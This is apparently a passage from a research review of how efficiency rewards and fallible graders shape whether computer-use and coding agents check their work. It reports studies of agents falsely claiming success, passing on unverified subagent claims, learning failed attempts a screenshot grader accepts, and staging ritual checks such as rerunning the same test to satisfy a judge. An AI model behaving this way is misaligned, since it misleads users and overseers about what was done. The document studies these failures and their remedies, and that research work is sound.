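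The same study roughly indicates how many failures an agent could repair if it knew about them. After a failed attempt, the software reported only that the agent had not succeeded and let it try again, up to five times. Success rose from 57.6% to 64.5% for GPT-5, from 70.2% to 73.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 50.8% to 62.3% for Kimi K2.5. The agents thus recovered about 16%, 10% and 23% of their failures, respectively.

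A real check could help more than this message because it can show the agent what went wrong. It could also help less because it can miss the error, and some of the retries may have succeeded by luck. But the modest gains suggest that the agent would still fail many of these tasks even if it checked perfectly. For those tasks, the main benefit of a check would be that the agent reports the failure accurately.

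### Developers' reports and real coding sessions

AI companies have begun to look for false reports by their own models, and they describe some of the results in system cards, which summarise the testing of new models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims. In one card, Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. It could then tell a user that a file is correct without having opened it.

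OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. This finding confirms that the problem occurs in current models, but it doesn't give a rate for agents that operate a screen.

The best evidence from everyday use also comes from coding. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents gave developers during real work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. The 435 reports include those on successful work, and a single wrong detail is enough to count, so the 37% doesn't measure how often agents report success on failed tasks. In one session, for example, an agent correctly created four new to-do files but misstated the total.

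The team also analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and 6% misreported the result of a check. In one such case, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the line of output that gave the number of files examined. It then reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Another agent reported "Done" after its changes passed 225 tests, but it had pushed them to the wrong repository.

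Both agents had run real checks but claimed more than the results supported, much like the agents that mistook an accepted transfer job for a delivered file. But the collection leaves out false claims that the user didn't notice, so it can't show how common each kind of error is among failures that nobody catches.

### Why these rates can't be assigned to efficiency rewards

These studies compare finished models, most of them commercial, rather than versions of one model trained with different rewards. Without knowing the training objective, we can't tell whether an agent stopped early because its developers had rewarded short attempts. Some of the results are consistent with that explanation. Advani's agents made more false claims per failure on easy tasks, and a reward like MobileRL's gives agents the least reason to check their work in short tasks.

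The rates also vary widely between types of task. With the same eight model families, silent failures made up almost half of the failures in tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks but only 3% in its telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also inspect the system's state, which may expose a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the telecom tasks produced only 15 silent failures and may differ in other ways.

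The measured rate also depends on the harness, the software around the model, so a developer could change the rate substantially without retraining the model. The two AppWorld agent designs that Advani excluded never wrote "fail", so whenever they failed a task and reported a status, they falsely claimed success. In the two designs he kept, the rates of false success claims were 75% and 77%.

Limits during testing might cause an agent to stop early even if its training never rewarded speed. Yin and colleagues allowed 40 actions per run, and Orzechowski and colleagues allowed eight rounds of tool calls, which restricts how long an agent can keep checking for a file.

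Training could also produce false success reports when the reward ignores length. Under one such reward, coding agents ran fewer tests as training went on. A grader that favours confident endings could teach an agent to claim success, and an agent may also have learned to report success simply to stop. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, found many false success reports from agents that had made no progress. These agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop, and it isn't possible to tell which from their behaviour alone.

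## Tests of the graders that supply the training reward

An agent that skips a check loses reward only if something has gone wrong and the grader detects it. If a spreadsheet was never saved but the grader passes the attempt, the agent earns the full reward plus any bonus for a short attempt, and training reinforces both the skipped check and the false report of success.

A grader can make two kinds of error: accepting a failed attempt or rejecting a successful one. Suppose it accepts a share a of failed attempts and rejects a share b of successful ones. Under MobileRL's reward at full strength, a perfect two-step check in the spreadsheet task breaks even when saves fail with probability

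p = (1 − b) / (6 × (1 − a − b))

If the grader never accepts a failure, the break-even rate stays at 1/6 however often it rejects successes, because wrong rejections lower the reward for checked and unchecked attempts in the same proportion. Accepted failures raise the break-even rate. Researchers found that one widely used grader accepts 45% of failures (a) and rejects 24% of successes (b). With that grader, saves would have to fail 41% of the time before checking increased the expected reward.

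### What each kind of grader sees

A grading program opens the saved workbook, reads the cell and compares it with the expected value, without checking the screen. After the failed save, the file still holds the old figure, so the program returns 0. In some OSWorld tasks, however, the environment's software saves the workbook before the program opens it, so the failed save may not lead to a 0. Someone has to write such a program for every task, and it can reject a correct result that its author didn't foresee.

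A screenshot grader, such as the one in MobileGUI-RL, is a vision-language model that receives the instruction, some of the recorded screenshots and often a list of the agent's actions. If the last screenshot came just before the dialog opened, the failed attempt looks the same to the grader as a successful one, unless the agent reopened the file.

A probing grader takes over the machine after the agent finishes. It starts with the same screenshots, and if they don't settle the question, it opens files and menus to look for more evidence. Here it would find the unanswered dialog, or reopen the file and find the old figure. It also has to avoid changing what it inspects, because answering the dialog could save the file and turn the failure into a success. In VeriCUA, a grader of this kind, the component that operates the machine is therefore instructed not to save, edit or delete anything.

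### How often screenshot graders accept failures

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three screenshot graders with human judgments of 140 attempts at web tasks. WebVoyager's grader reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the screenshots most relevant to the task and also reads the list of actions. The paper's own Universal Verifier writes a list of success criteria before it receives the attempt, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and relies on the screenshots when they contradict the agent's claims.

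| Grader and model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Cohen's kappa | Break-even rate for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 41% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 20% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 25% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 20% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 17% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The last column applies the formula above, assuming each grader misses failed saves at the same rate as other failures.

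The rates are rough because the set contains only about 60 failures. On a second set of 106 attempts, the graders accepted a larger share of the failures: 60% for WebVoyager with GPT-4o, 40% for WebJudge with o4-mini and 8% for the Universal Verifier.

Giving the two older graders a newer model mainly made them stricter. They accepted far fewer failures in the first set but rejected many more successes. This is an improvement for checks, because accepted failures raise the break-even rate, but a mixed result for training in general, because the agent gets fewer rewarded attempts to learn from.

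The Universal Verifier could miss more than 1% of failed saves, because the human labels behind the 1% figure also came from recorded attempts. Both the people and the verifier could miss a failure that left no trace on the screen. People miss visible failures too. In the second set, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the verifier's reasoning, nearly all from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures that the annotators had overlooked.

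Desktop tasks show the effect of the type of evidence more clearly. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probing grader called VAGEN and compares it with several others on 361 OSWorld tasks. The graders and the agent that attempted the tasks all used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares the graders' verdicts with human ones.

| Evidence the grader used | Accuracy | Accepted attempts that had failed | Successes rejected |
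|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8% | 14.3% | 27.2% |
| Final screenshot and all actions, judged by sub-goal | 80.2% | 7.4% | 23.0% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| Probing with an earlier method, ProRe | 87.3% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Probing with VAGEN | 92.9% | 6.0% | 4.8% |

Giving the grader 15 screenshots instead of one made it much more accurate, mostly because it rejected fewer successful attempts. The share of accepted attempts that had failed barely changed. This may be because, as in the spreadsheet task, 15 screenshots of an unsaved sheet can look as convincing as one.

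A grader has more failures to miss when the agent fails more often. Among attempts by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, 32% of those accepted based on the final screenshot had failed, compared with 12% of those accepted by VAGEN. Training usually starts with a weak agent, so wrongly accepted attempts can account for a large part of the early reward.

The grading programs that come with OSWorld tended to make the opposite error. The published figures imply that people accepted about 66% of the stronger agent's attempts, while the programs accepted 56%. *SeekJudge* reports a similar pattern in a separate set of about 1,000 attempts. An AI coding agent used as the grader disagreed with the programs on 71 attempts, and a person who did not know which grader had given which verdict sided with the AI grader in 48 of those cases. But a reviewer who works from screenshots could miss that a file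 was not saved and side with the wrong grader.

### Graders that probe, and when they stop

VAGEN's accuracy depends partly on its access to the machine. When Cui and colleagues removed its tools for interacting with the machine, its agreement with OSWorld's grading programs fell from 83.1% to 78.5% on the stronger agent's attempts and from 85.0% to 79.2% on the weaker agent's. Most of the drop came from removing mouse and keyboard control. Removing only the ability to run commands and code lowered agreement by about a percentage point or less.

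To save effort, VAGEN first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then at earlier screenshots, and probes the machine only if it still can't tell whether the task succeeded. Even so, judging each of the stronger agent's attempts took an average of 17.4 steps. These steps don't count towards the agent's trajectory, but the developer still pays for them. Stopping early is also risky when the screen is misleading. If VAGEN took the new figure in the sheet as clear evidence of success, it would never reopen the file.

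The developers of VeriCUA trained their grader with an explicit reward for this decision. One model, the judge, lists what the task requires and marks each item as satisfied, violated or uncertain. If anything decisive is uncertain, a second model operates the machine to find out, for up to two rounds of 15 steps. Training rewarded the judge as follows:

| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
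|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |

A judge that reaches no verdict gets −1.0. The judge's reward also favours efficiency, so the judge, like the agent it grades, has to choose whether to check. Probing earns 0.7 if it always gives the right answer. Judging from screenshots alone earns more on average if the verdict is right more than about 82% of the time. Suppose 5% of saves fail and the screenshots look the same either way. Accepting every attempt would then earn 0.915 on average, so a judge that maximised this reward would never probe, and the agent would get full reward for every failed save. Probing would earn the judge more only if over about 18% of saves failed. That is close to the 16.7% failure rate at which the agent's own check breaks even under MobileRL's reward.

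In tests on recorded OSWorld attempts, the trained grader agreed with the benchmark's programs 82.0% of the time when it could probe and 74.1% when it could not. Uncertain verdicts count as wrong, so part of this gain may come simply from resolving them. The test also leaves out intermittent failures like the late dialog, because VeriCUA kept only attempts whose outcome was the same in six re-runs.

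They then trained one agent with the trained grader and another with the untrained version. The untrained grader agreed with OSWorld's programs on 77.8% of attempts and the trained one on 81.4%. Wrong rejections fell from 10.0% to 4.6%, and undecided verdicts from 1.9% to 0.4%, which could account for the whole improvement in agreement. The 4.6% may be a share of all verdicts or only of successful attempts. Either way, wrong acceptances make up at least 13.6 of the trained grader's 18.6 points of disagreement, so most of its remaining errors are the kind that lets an agent skip a check without penalty.

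The trained grader tried to probe in only 4.3% of verdicts during this run, down from 5.7% for the untrained one. But it got better at deciding what to inspect. For example, to check whether a presentation setting was off, it named both the setting and the menu containing it, and the second model confirmed the answer in two steps. A request that named only the setting led to nine steps and no answer.

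The agent trained with the better grader solved 47.1% of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 45.7% for the agent trained with the untrained grader. The difference is four tasks, which is weak evidence that better grading produced a better agent.

### What agents learn from a fallible grader

A grader's error rate can change during training, because the agent learns whatever the grader rewards. *SeekJudge* measured this by grading each training attempt twice, once with the model that supplied the reward and once with OSWorld's own programs. The table shows how much the pass rate under each grader rose over 75 training steps, averaged over browser, presentation and operating-system tasks.

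| Screenshot grader supplying the reward | Rise according to that grader | Rise according to OSWorld's programs |
|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |

At the start of training, CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points lower than the programs'. By the end, it was 17.7 points higher. Occasional errors in the programs can't easily explain this reversal. The agent had apparently learned to produce failed attempts that CUAJudge accepted. The experiment did not include an efficiency reward, but adding one would favour the shortest of these attempts.

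The same experiments show that a screenshot grader can train a good agent. On tasks held out from training, agents trained with SeekJudge had a success rate 3.3 points higher than agents trained with OSWorld's programs, with a standard error of 1.15 points. SeekJudge can give scores between pass and fail, and it examines screenshots one at a time instead of many at once. However, OSWorld's programs also measured these final success rates, so where the environment saves the file before grading, an agent could have stopped saving its work without lowering its score.

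### Rewards for visible proof

Screenshot graders could also encourage checks. An agent that reopens the file and displays the new figure gives the grader better evidence, which may prevent a wrong rejection. The Universal Verifier rejected 32% of successful attempts in its first test. Suppose it accepts 68% of good spreadsheets without a check and 84% with one. Under MobileRL's reward, an agent would then average 0.68 without the check and 0.70 with it, so checking would raise its average reward even if saves never fail. The 84% is an assumption, since Rosset and colleagues did not measure how many rejections came from missing proof.

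Some scoring rules favour visible evidence. The Universal Verifier's output includes a score for how well the agent carried out the task, and the guidelines for that score call for a penalty when the agent claims success without evidence. *SeekJudge* scores how reliable the evidence of success is and how redundant the agent's path is, so it could both reward and penalise the same check. A small statistical model combines these scores, so the net effect depends on what that model has learned.

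But a grader that requires visible evidence of a check may accept something that only looks like one. Scrolling to the edited cell before declaring the task done takes one step and displays the new figure whether or not the file has saved. If the grader accepted this as readily as reopening the file, the agent would receive a reward of 0.76 in the same example, more than for the real check. A screenshot grader combined with an efficiency reward therefore favours the shortest sequence of steps that the grader accepts as a check.

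Some evidence suggests that extra screenshots that look relevant can make a grader more lenient, even when they prove nothing. *SeekJudge* describes a test in which CUAJudge, running on a small model, always received the screenshot that settled the question. As the researchers added other screenshots from the same attempt, the share of its acceptances that were correct fell from 56% to 45%, while it missed slightly fewer successes. Meaningless images of the same size did not cause this decline.

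Advani found a related weakness in models that judged customer-service agents from transcripts. Given a random pair of one false claim of success and one real success, the best judge ranked them correctly 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three judges also rated failed attempts with confident closing messages as more complete than those in which the agent admitted the problem, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a preliminary test, rewriting an admission in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

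When the judges were given only a list of software calls from AppWorld, they tended to treat a long list as a sign of completion, even if no call had changed anything. An agent trained with such a judge could earn reward by reading the same data repeatedly. The best ranking score in this test was 54%, but it is hard to interpret because every attempt had failed. A judge that correctly marked them all as failures would also score about 50%.

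Advani's judges did not supply a training reward, and they graded transcripts from agents that don't use a screen. CUAJudge did supply one, but the pass rates don't show whether the agent trained with it learned to display proof, to sound confident or to do something else. It is plausible that screenshot graders make real checks more common, and also plausible that they make imitation checks more common, but these experiments test neither possibility.

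A grader that probes relies less on the agent's proof because it can check the result directly. VeriCUA also instructs its judge not to treat a "Done" or a click on Save as evidence on its own. But VeriCUA seldom probed during training, so an agent could still gain from leaving a convincing final screen.

### What CUA-Gym's reward programs solve

The main obstacle to grading with programs is the work of writing them. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work with AI coding agents and produces 32,112 training tasks in 110 environments, 16 of them desktop applications and the rest imitations of web applications. One agent sets up two copies of the machine, one in its starting state and one with the task completed. A second agent writes the reward program without seeing the first agent's code. The system accepts the program only if it gives the completed copy 1 and the starting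 copy 0. A scan also rejects programs that take shortcuts, such as giving credit merely because a file exists.

These rules suit the spreadsheet task well. A failed save leaves the file as it was at the start, so a program that gives the untouched file 0 should also give the failed save 0, provided nothing saves the workbook before grading. What the screen shows and what the agent reports don't affect the score. In the web imitations, the software also ignores changes that come only from viewing a page, such as the time of the last visit, so viewing a page to check the work doesn't lower the score.

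A later quality filter could weaken this protection. A strong model attempts each task, and both the reward program and a screenshot grader score the results. If the two disagree too much, the system sends the program back for revision. This can expose a program that is too narrow. But if the screen shows the new figure and the file has not been saved, the reward program is right and the screenshot grader is wrong, so a revision could make the program worse.

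Many of the programs also give partial credit. If a missed error affects one of four equally weighted requirements, the attempt still earns 0.75. With a step penalty of 0.01, a perfect two-step check breaks even at an error rate of 8%, compared with 2% without partial credit. As with MobileRL and MobileGUI-RL, an agent gains nothing by reporting a failure.

The larger gap is that the web imitations leave out network delays, rate limits and rare server failures, an omission Wang and colleagues acknowledge. As in AppWorld, a check can therefore catch the agent's own mistakes, but the server never silently drops a save during training, so the agent never loses reward for failing to notice a dropped save.

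CUA-Gym has no explicit length reward, but its agents have a step limit, and training shortened their trajectories by 33% to 45% at similar task performance. The agents had learned to issue several actions in one turn, and the number of actions per turn rose from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9. That increase is enough to explain the shorter trajectories even if the agents took as many actions as before, so the result is not evidence that they dropped checks. But they saw fewer screenshots between actions. Wang and colleagues read the attempts and found that agents batched predictable sequences, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format, but not actions whose results they needed to see, such as those involving dialogs.

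## Trials of methods that restore checks

With a more accurate grader, the agent loses more reward for the failures it misses, but it still has to discover the check during training. Several teams have added checks more directly, by building them into the software around the agent, rewarding the agent for checking, or training it to check better. None of them started with an agent that had learned to skip checks under an efficiency reward, and most of their agents run commands or call software tools rather than operate a screen. Their trials show how well the added checks work and how much overhead they create, but not whether they would reverse the effect of an efficiency reward.

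### A separate checker at the finish

*StateAct* describes an agent for long desktop tasks that edits files mainly by running code and passes the few jobs that need a mouse to a GUI agent. When the main agent tries to finish, a separate checker called the finish gate inspects the result. The checker sees only the instruction and the machine, so the agent's confident account of its work can't influence it. It has to find the file or database the user asked about, and it can't accept evidence from a side file the agent made. If it rejects the result, the agent is told what is missing and tries again, for up to three rounds.

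In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder listed all 14, but the gate read the calendar's own data and found only eight. The unsaved spreadsheet is the same kind of failure, which the gate could detect by reading the file on disk.

Using Claude Opus 4.8, the system completed 26.9% of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 with the gate and 23.1% without it, a difference of four tasks. The gate sent the agent back in 28 tasks, and it completed six of them. The table compares the gate's last verdict with the benchmark's grading for the 105 tasks that reached the gate.

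| Result according to the benchmark | Gate accepted | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28 | 1 |
| Not fully correct | 68 | 8 |

The gate wrongly rejected only one of 29 correct results. This may understate how often it made that error, because the table leaves out cases where the gate first rejected a correct result, then accepted it after the agent had done unnecessary work.

Wrong acceptances were far more common. Of the 96 results the gate accepted, 68 (71%) still contained an error. Only 14 of those errors were of the kind the gate should catch, such as a missing or misplaced file. Most of the others were wrong values or faulty reasoning, and a checker that interprets the same sources the same way will reach the same wrong value.

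The paper doesn't report the gate's cost. The whole system averages about 155 model turns per task, compared with 103 when the same model works through screenshots, but costs about $7.80 per task instead of $72. The savings from working in code are large enough to hide any cost the gate adds.

### Asking for evidence, or for agreement

*CANDID* takes its strict verifier from *VLAA-GUI* (2026). The verifier requires evidence that a save or a sent message took effect, and the software treats an uncertain verdict as a rejection. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a similar visual verifier that also checks whether protected fields still show their old values. By contrast, Sun and colleagues tell their judge not to return "uncertain" after a probe just because the evidence is limited.

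*CANDID* uses its version of the verifier only as a comparison for its own method. The test used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model small enough to run locally, on 361 OSWorld tasks with a 50-step limit. The agent solved 35.3% without the verifier and 34.2% with it. The drop could be due to chance, but the verifier clearly did not produce a large gain.

One reason is that the verifier rarely rejected anything. It accepted the agent's claim to be done in 95 of the 112 failed tasks. Another is that the agent often ignored rejections, declaring the task done again after 73% of them. Only four of the 117 successful tasks had a rejected claim, and even those rejections may have been justified, because the agent could have fixed its work afterward.

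When the agent proposes DONE, *CANDID*'s own method samples four more actions from the same model at the same screen. It accepts DONE, without requiring evidence, if all four agree, and otherwise continues with one of the other proposed actions. The table shows the effect on OpenCUA-7B, a small computer-use model, with a limit of 100 steps.

| | Without the agreement rule | With it |
|---|---|---|
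| Tasks solved | 26.1% | 30.6% |
| False claims of success | 241 | 172 |
| Attempts that reached the step limit | 19 | 65 |

The agent made about 70 fewer false claims of success but solved only about 16 more tasks. In most of the other cases, it seems to have run out of steps and failed visibly instead. This still helps the user, who learns that the task isn't done.

With both the agreement rule and a module that interrupts repeated actions, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B solved 38.8% of tasks instead of 35.3%, but its false claims of success rose from 97 to 105. Accuracy and false claims can rise together because an agent that escapes a loop may go on to finish the task or declare it finished too early.

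The combined method added 10% to the running time and slightly reduced the average number of steps. The agreement rule interrupted a claim of success in 18 of the 132 successful tasks where it ran. Some of these interruptions may have prevented a failure, and others may have delayed an agent that had already finished. Sampling alternatives at every step, rather than only at risky moments, cut false claims to 44 but lowered the success rate to 23.5% because most attempts ran out of steps.

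The agreement rule can prevent a premature DONE only if the model's samples disagree. In the spreadsheet task, all five samples could be DONE because the new figure is on the screen, and the software would accept that answer. If one sample were a wait action instead, the next screenshot might show the dialog.

### Paying for the check

These run-time methods leave the model unchanged. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) instead changes the model's training by adding a reward for individual actions to the usual outcome reward. Rules written in code score each action based on the action itself and the state of the machine before it. They penalize violations, such as submitting an untested change, and give credit for actions that meet a requirement, such as running the test.

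The penalty or credit applies only to the tokens of that action, unlike an outcome reward under GRPO. A credit for checking could also counter a length penalty in groups where every attempt succeeds.

Li and Shi tested this on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as reading a record before changing it. Agents trained on the outcome alone broke a rule in nearly every attempt. With the full method, agents broke no rules in nearly all attempts, and their success rate stayed high.

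On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, agents trained with the added penalties took 0.66 harmful actions per attempt, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on the outcome alone. Their success rates were 9.7% and 12.2% respectively, a difference within the variation between runs. The agents trained with penalties remained active, taking about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about four for the others.

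A penalty without an outcome reward works badly, because the agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. In a theorem-proving test, success fell to nearly zero in all three runs that used only a penalty. A GUI agent penalised for declaring a task done without reopening the file might never declare the task done. Li and Shi therefore keep the outcome reward and pair each penalty with a credit for the action they want.

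They also advise against using a model to judge compliance during training. One such judge caught every violation but raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Agents trained with it still committed 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 for agents trained with a coded rule, although the rule's results varied widely between runs.

More checks don't necessarily improve the work, even when the rules are written in code. In a software-repair experiment, rewarding an 8-billion-parameter model for running tests increased its testing to about 8 times per attempt in one run and 13 in another. The agent made fewer untested edits but still solved essentially none of the tasks.

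Another of their tasks can fail silently, much like the unsaved spreadsheet. Before writing to a protected file, the agent must read a second file that explains the access rules, and then request access. If it skips either step, the write reports success but changes nothing. Every method based only on rewards failed completely, because the agent never tried reading the access file and so never earned the credit. Adding a single demonstration raised success on new versions of the task to 100%. A credit for reopening files would do nothing for a GUI agent that never reopens them, so its developers would first have to demonstrate the check.

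### How a paid check becomes a ritual

When a model decides whether to reward a check, the agent can learn to imitate checking. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland et al., 2026) divides coding tasks into stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and verifying the fix. The agent's work must meet conditions at each stage. Code checks some of these conditions, and a language model judges the rest. A successful attempt earns 1 for the outcome, and the reward for the steps in each stage rises by 0.5 if the agent meets that stage's conditions and falls by 0.5 if it doesn't. These stage rewards apply only in groups of attempts where none succeed or at least 75% do.

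One condition requires the agent to repeat a cycle of fixing and retesting. The agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything in between. This is easier than finding the bug and earns the same stage reward, so training makes it more likely.

Wang and colleagues block this with penalties that code applies. The agent loses reward for running the same command three times in a row, printing fixed text, or repeating a command within a stage without changing anything in between. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without these penalties and tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

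The agent trained without the penalties repeated commands 67% more often than the untrained model and made 19% more tool calls than the agent trained with them. It fixed 49.4% of the bugs, compared with 56.0% for the agent trained with penalties and 44.0% for the untrained model, so the rituals reduced the benefit of training but did not eliminate it.

A GUI agent could similarly learn to reopen a file and close it without comparing the figure in it with the instruction. If the reward depends only on reopening the file, the agent receives as much reward for this as for a careful check.

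Penalising repetition can also discourage real checks. In the file-copying task that Orzechowski and colleagues studied, the agent had to keep checking the storage site until the file arrived. The rules in *Lean4AgenticRL* would penalise this, because the agent repeats the same command without changing anything in between. They also penalise commands that only wait.

### Teaching the agent to check better

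An agent that readily checks its work may still check it badly. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on 89 command-line tasks. For each attempt, they found the first complete solution, recreated the machine as it was at that point, and ran the official tests so they could compare the agent's later checks with the test results.

The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of attempts, although the prompt didn't ask them to. They caught 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, so they fixed roughly 30% of all wrong first solutions. When they found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. Of the errors they reported, 93% were real.

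The strongest agents weren't the best at catching errors. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its wrong solutions and repaired 75% of those, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B caught 70% and repaired 24% of those. Strong models may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving errors that are harder to catch.

These figures help explain why checking can be common in one setting and rare in another. Suppose a two-step check rescues 30% of failures in a 10-step task and each repair takes three steps. Under MobileRL's reward at full strength, the check is worthwhile only if more than 45% of unchecked attempts fail. Even this unreliable check would therefore be worthwhile for the command-line agents, whose first solutions were wrong 68% of the time, but not for a save that fails 5% of the time.

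Luo and colleagues then trained three models to check and repair their own work. Each model first produced a complete solution, right or wrong. A stronger model then took over, with instructions to check the solution, repair any error and check again. They kept only the runs that ended in success, deleted those instructions, and trained the weaker model to imitate what the stronger one did after taking over.

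Training raised the share of tasks the models solved by 10 to 17 percentage points. The trained models beat those trained on the stronger model's complete runs by 4 to 9 points, which suggests that practice on their own mistakes helped. Part of the gain came from more accurate first solutions rather than better checking. First-solution accuracy rose by 5.5 points on average, and the net improvement after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. The trained models turned a correct first solution into a wrong final one in fewer than 2% of attempts.

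On tasks that each model could solve both before and after training, the trained models took 12% to 36% fewer turns but generated 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens, because they reasoned more in each turn. Total tokens processed still fell, slightly or substantially depending on the model, because with fewer turns the models reread the history less often.

### More verification can make an agent less reliable

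*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of verification directly. Its agents handle customer requests by calling software tools. A second model, the critic, reviews each proposed action before it runs and can send it back for revision. As with checks made after an action, the agent has to act on feedback that may be wrong.

The researchers allowed two to five rounds of revision and measured reliability as success in all four runs of the same task. More rounds used more tokens but didn't steadily improve reliability. One agent did best with three rounds and another with four.

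The quality of the critic mattered more. The table shows results for the same agent, Qwen3-32B, with different critics. The last column comes from the published figures for the critics' verdicts.

| Critic | Success in one run | Success in all four runs | Correct actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1, instructed by prompt | 22.8% | 6.0% | 66% |
| Trained, 4 billion parameters | 31.8% | 15.9% | 18% |
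| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 30.4% | 19.5% | 15% |

As a critic, GPT-4.1 rejected about two thirds of the correct actions, which made the agent revise them needlessly. A trained critic avoided most of these mistaken rejections and improved reliability, although success in a single run hardly changed.

Even a trained critic could lower an agent's success rate. On shop tasks like those used in training, a small agent that had learned from the critic's feedback succeeded in all four runs on 16.5% of tasks without the critic and 9.6% with it. A larger agent improved from 11.1% to 27.8% with its critic on telecom tasks, which were new to it, but there were only 18 of these tasks.

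### Which checks would survive training for speed

None of these trials tested whether agents keep a restored check when training for speed continues. Li and Shi added a per-step penalty in one variant and found that it slowed learning, but they didn't report its effect on checks. The best guide to whether a check would last is therefore how each method would affect the agent's reward under an efficiency objective.

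*StateAct*'s gate has the best chance of surviving training with a step penalty because it runs outside the agent's trajectory, so its checks don't count as steps. The penalty also wouldn't apply to the automatic tests that Tang and colleagues built into their coding agent's submission tool. Correction rounds would still count as steps, which would give the agent a reason to get the work right before finishing. But an agent trained with the gate could also drop its own checks, since the gate's checks add no steps. It would then be less reliable without the gate, much as Tang and colleagues' agent did worse when they removed its tools.

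The agreement rule in *CANDID* also adds no steps of its own, but training could weaken it in another way. When Qwen3-VL-8B proposed DONE, its other samples all agreed 88% of the time, compared with 41% for OpenCUA-7B. The researchers left the rule off for Qwen3-VL-8B because the model offered so few useful alternatives. If an efficiency reward makes DONE more likely in every sample, the rule will still run but reject very little.

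An agent that receives a credit for checking its work will keep doing so only while the credit exceeds the reward it loses by taking extra steps. Under MobileRL's reward at full strength, two extra steps reduce the reward by 0.17 in a 10-step task and by 0.29 in a five-step task, so a credit added to that reward would have to be larger than these amounts. Li and Shi scale their action rewards separately from the outcome reward, so whether a credit is large enough in their method would depend on the weight given to each.

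They also phase out the credits once the agent reliably follows the rules, because continuing to award them led to needlessly long attempts. Any remaining length penalty would then discourage the check again. Developers could reduce this pressure by removing the discount, as in *ProCredit*, or by discarding groups with identical outcomes, as in FrogNano.

The models that Luo and colleagues taught to check took fewer turns, so a step penalty would favour them, but a penalty on generated tokens, like FrogNano's, could work against them. Saving turns this way would be harder for a GUI agent, which often needs a new screenshot before it can choose the next click.

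Better checking makes a check more likely to increase the agent's reward. If training doubled the share of failures that a check rescues, from 30% to 60%, the break-even error rate in the earlier example would fall from 45% to 29%. That would preserve checks on work that often goes wrong, but an agent whose saves fail 5% of the time would still earn more reward by skipping the checks.

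## Steps saved against silent failures added

Each skipped check saves the user a little time and money, but some of the skipped checks would have caught a silent failure. An efficiency reward sets how much weight the agent gives to savings relative to failures, without measuring what either is worth to the user. To estimate that worth, we need to know how much time and money a step takes.

### The price of a step

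*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed two leading open-source agents of 2025, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. According to slides for the paper, a typical step takes 20 to 30 seconds. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues think a person could do in under 30 seconds.

Clicking and typing took less than 2% of the time. Calls to large models took most of it, because the agents plan every action and then either judge several candidate actions or reflect on the last one. Reflection alone took a third of Agent S2's time, though it adds no steps. In that stage, a model checks the new screenshot to decide whether the action worked.

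Each call also includes the history of the task so far, so late steps can take up to three times as long as early ones. A check at the end of a task therefore takes longer than an average step.

Newer agents are faster. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of 56 agent configurations on 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, scored 90.8% and took about 90 seconds and $0.53 in model fees per task. It sends actions in batches and receives a new screenshot after each batch. An average task took 19 actions in about six batches, or about 15 seconds and 9 cents per batch.

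At its highest reasoning setting and limited to one action per screenshot, Astra took 183 seconds and 16.5 steps per task, or about 11 seconds per step.

### Savings that leave checks alone

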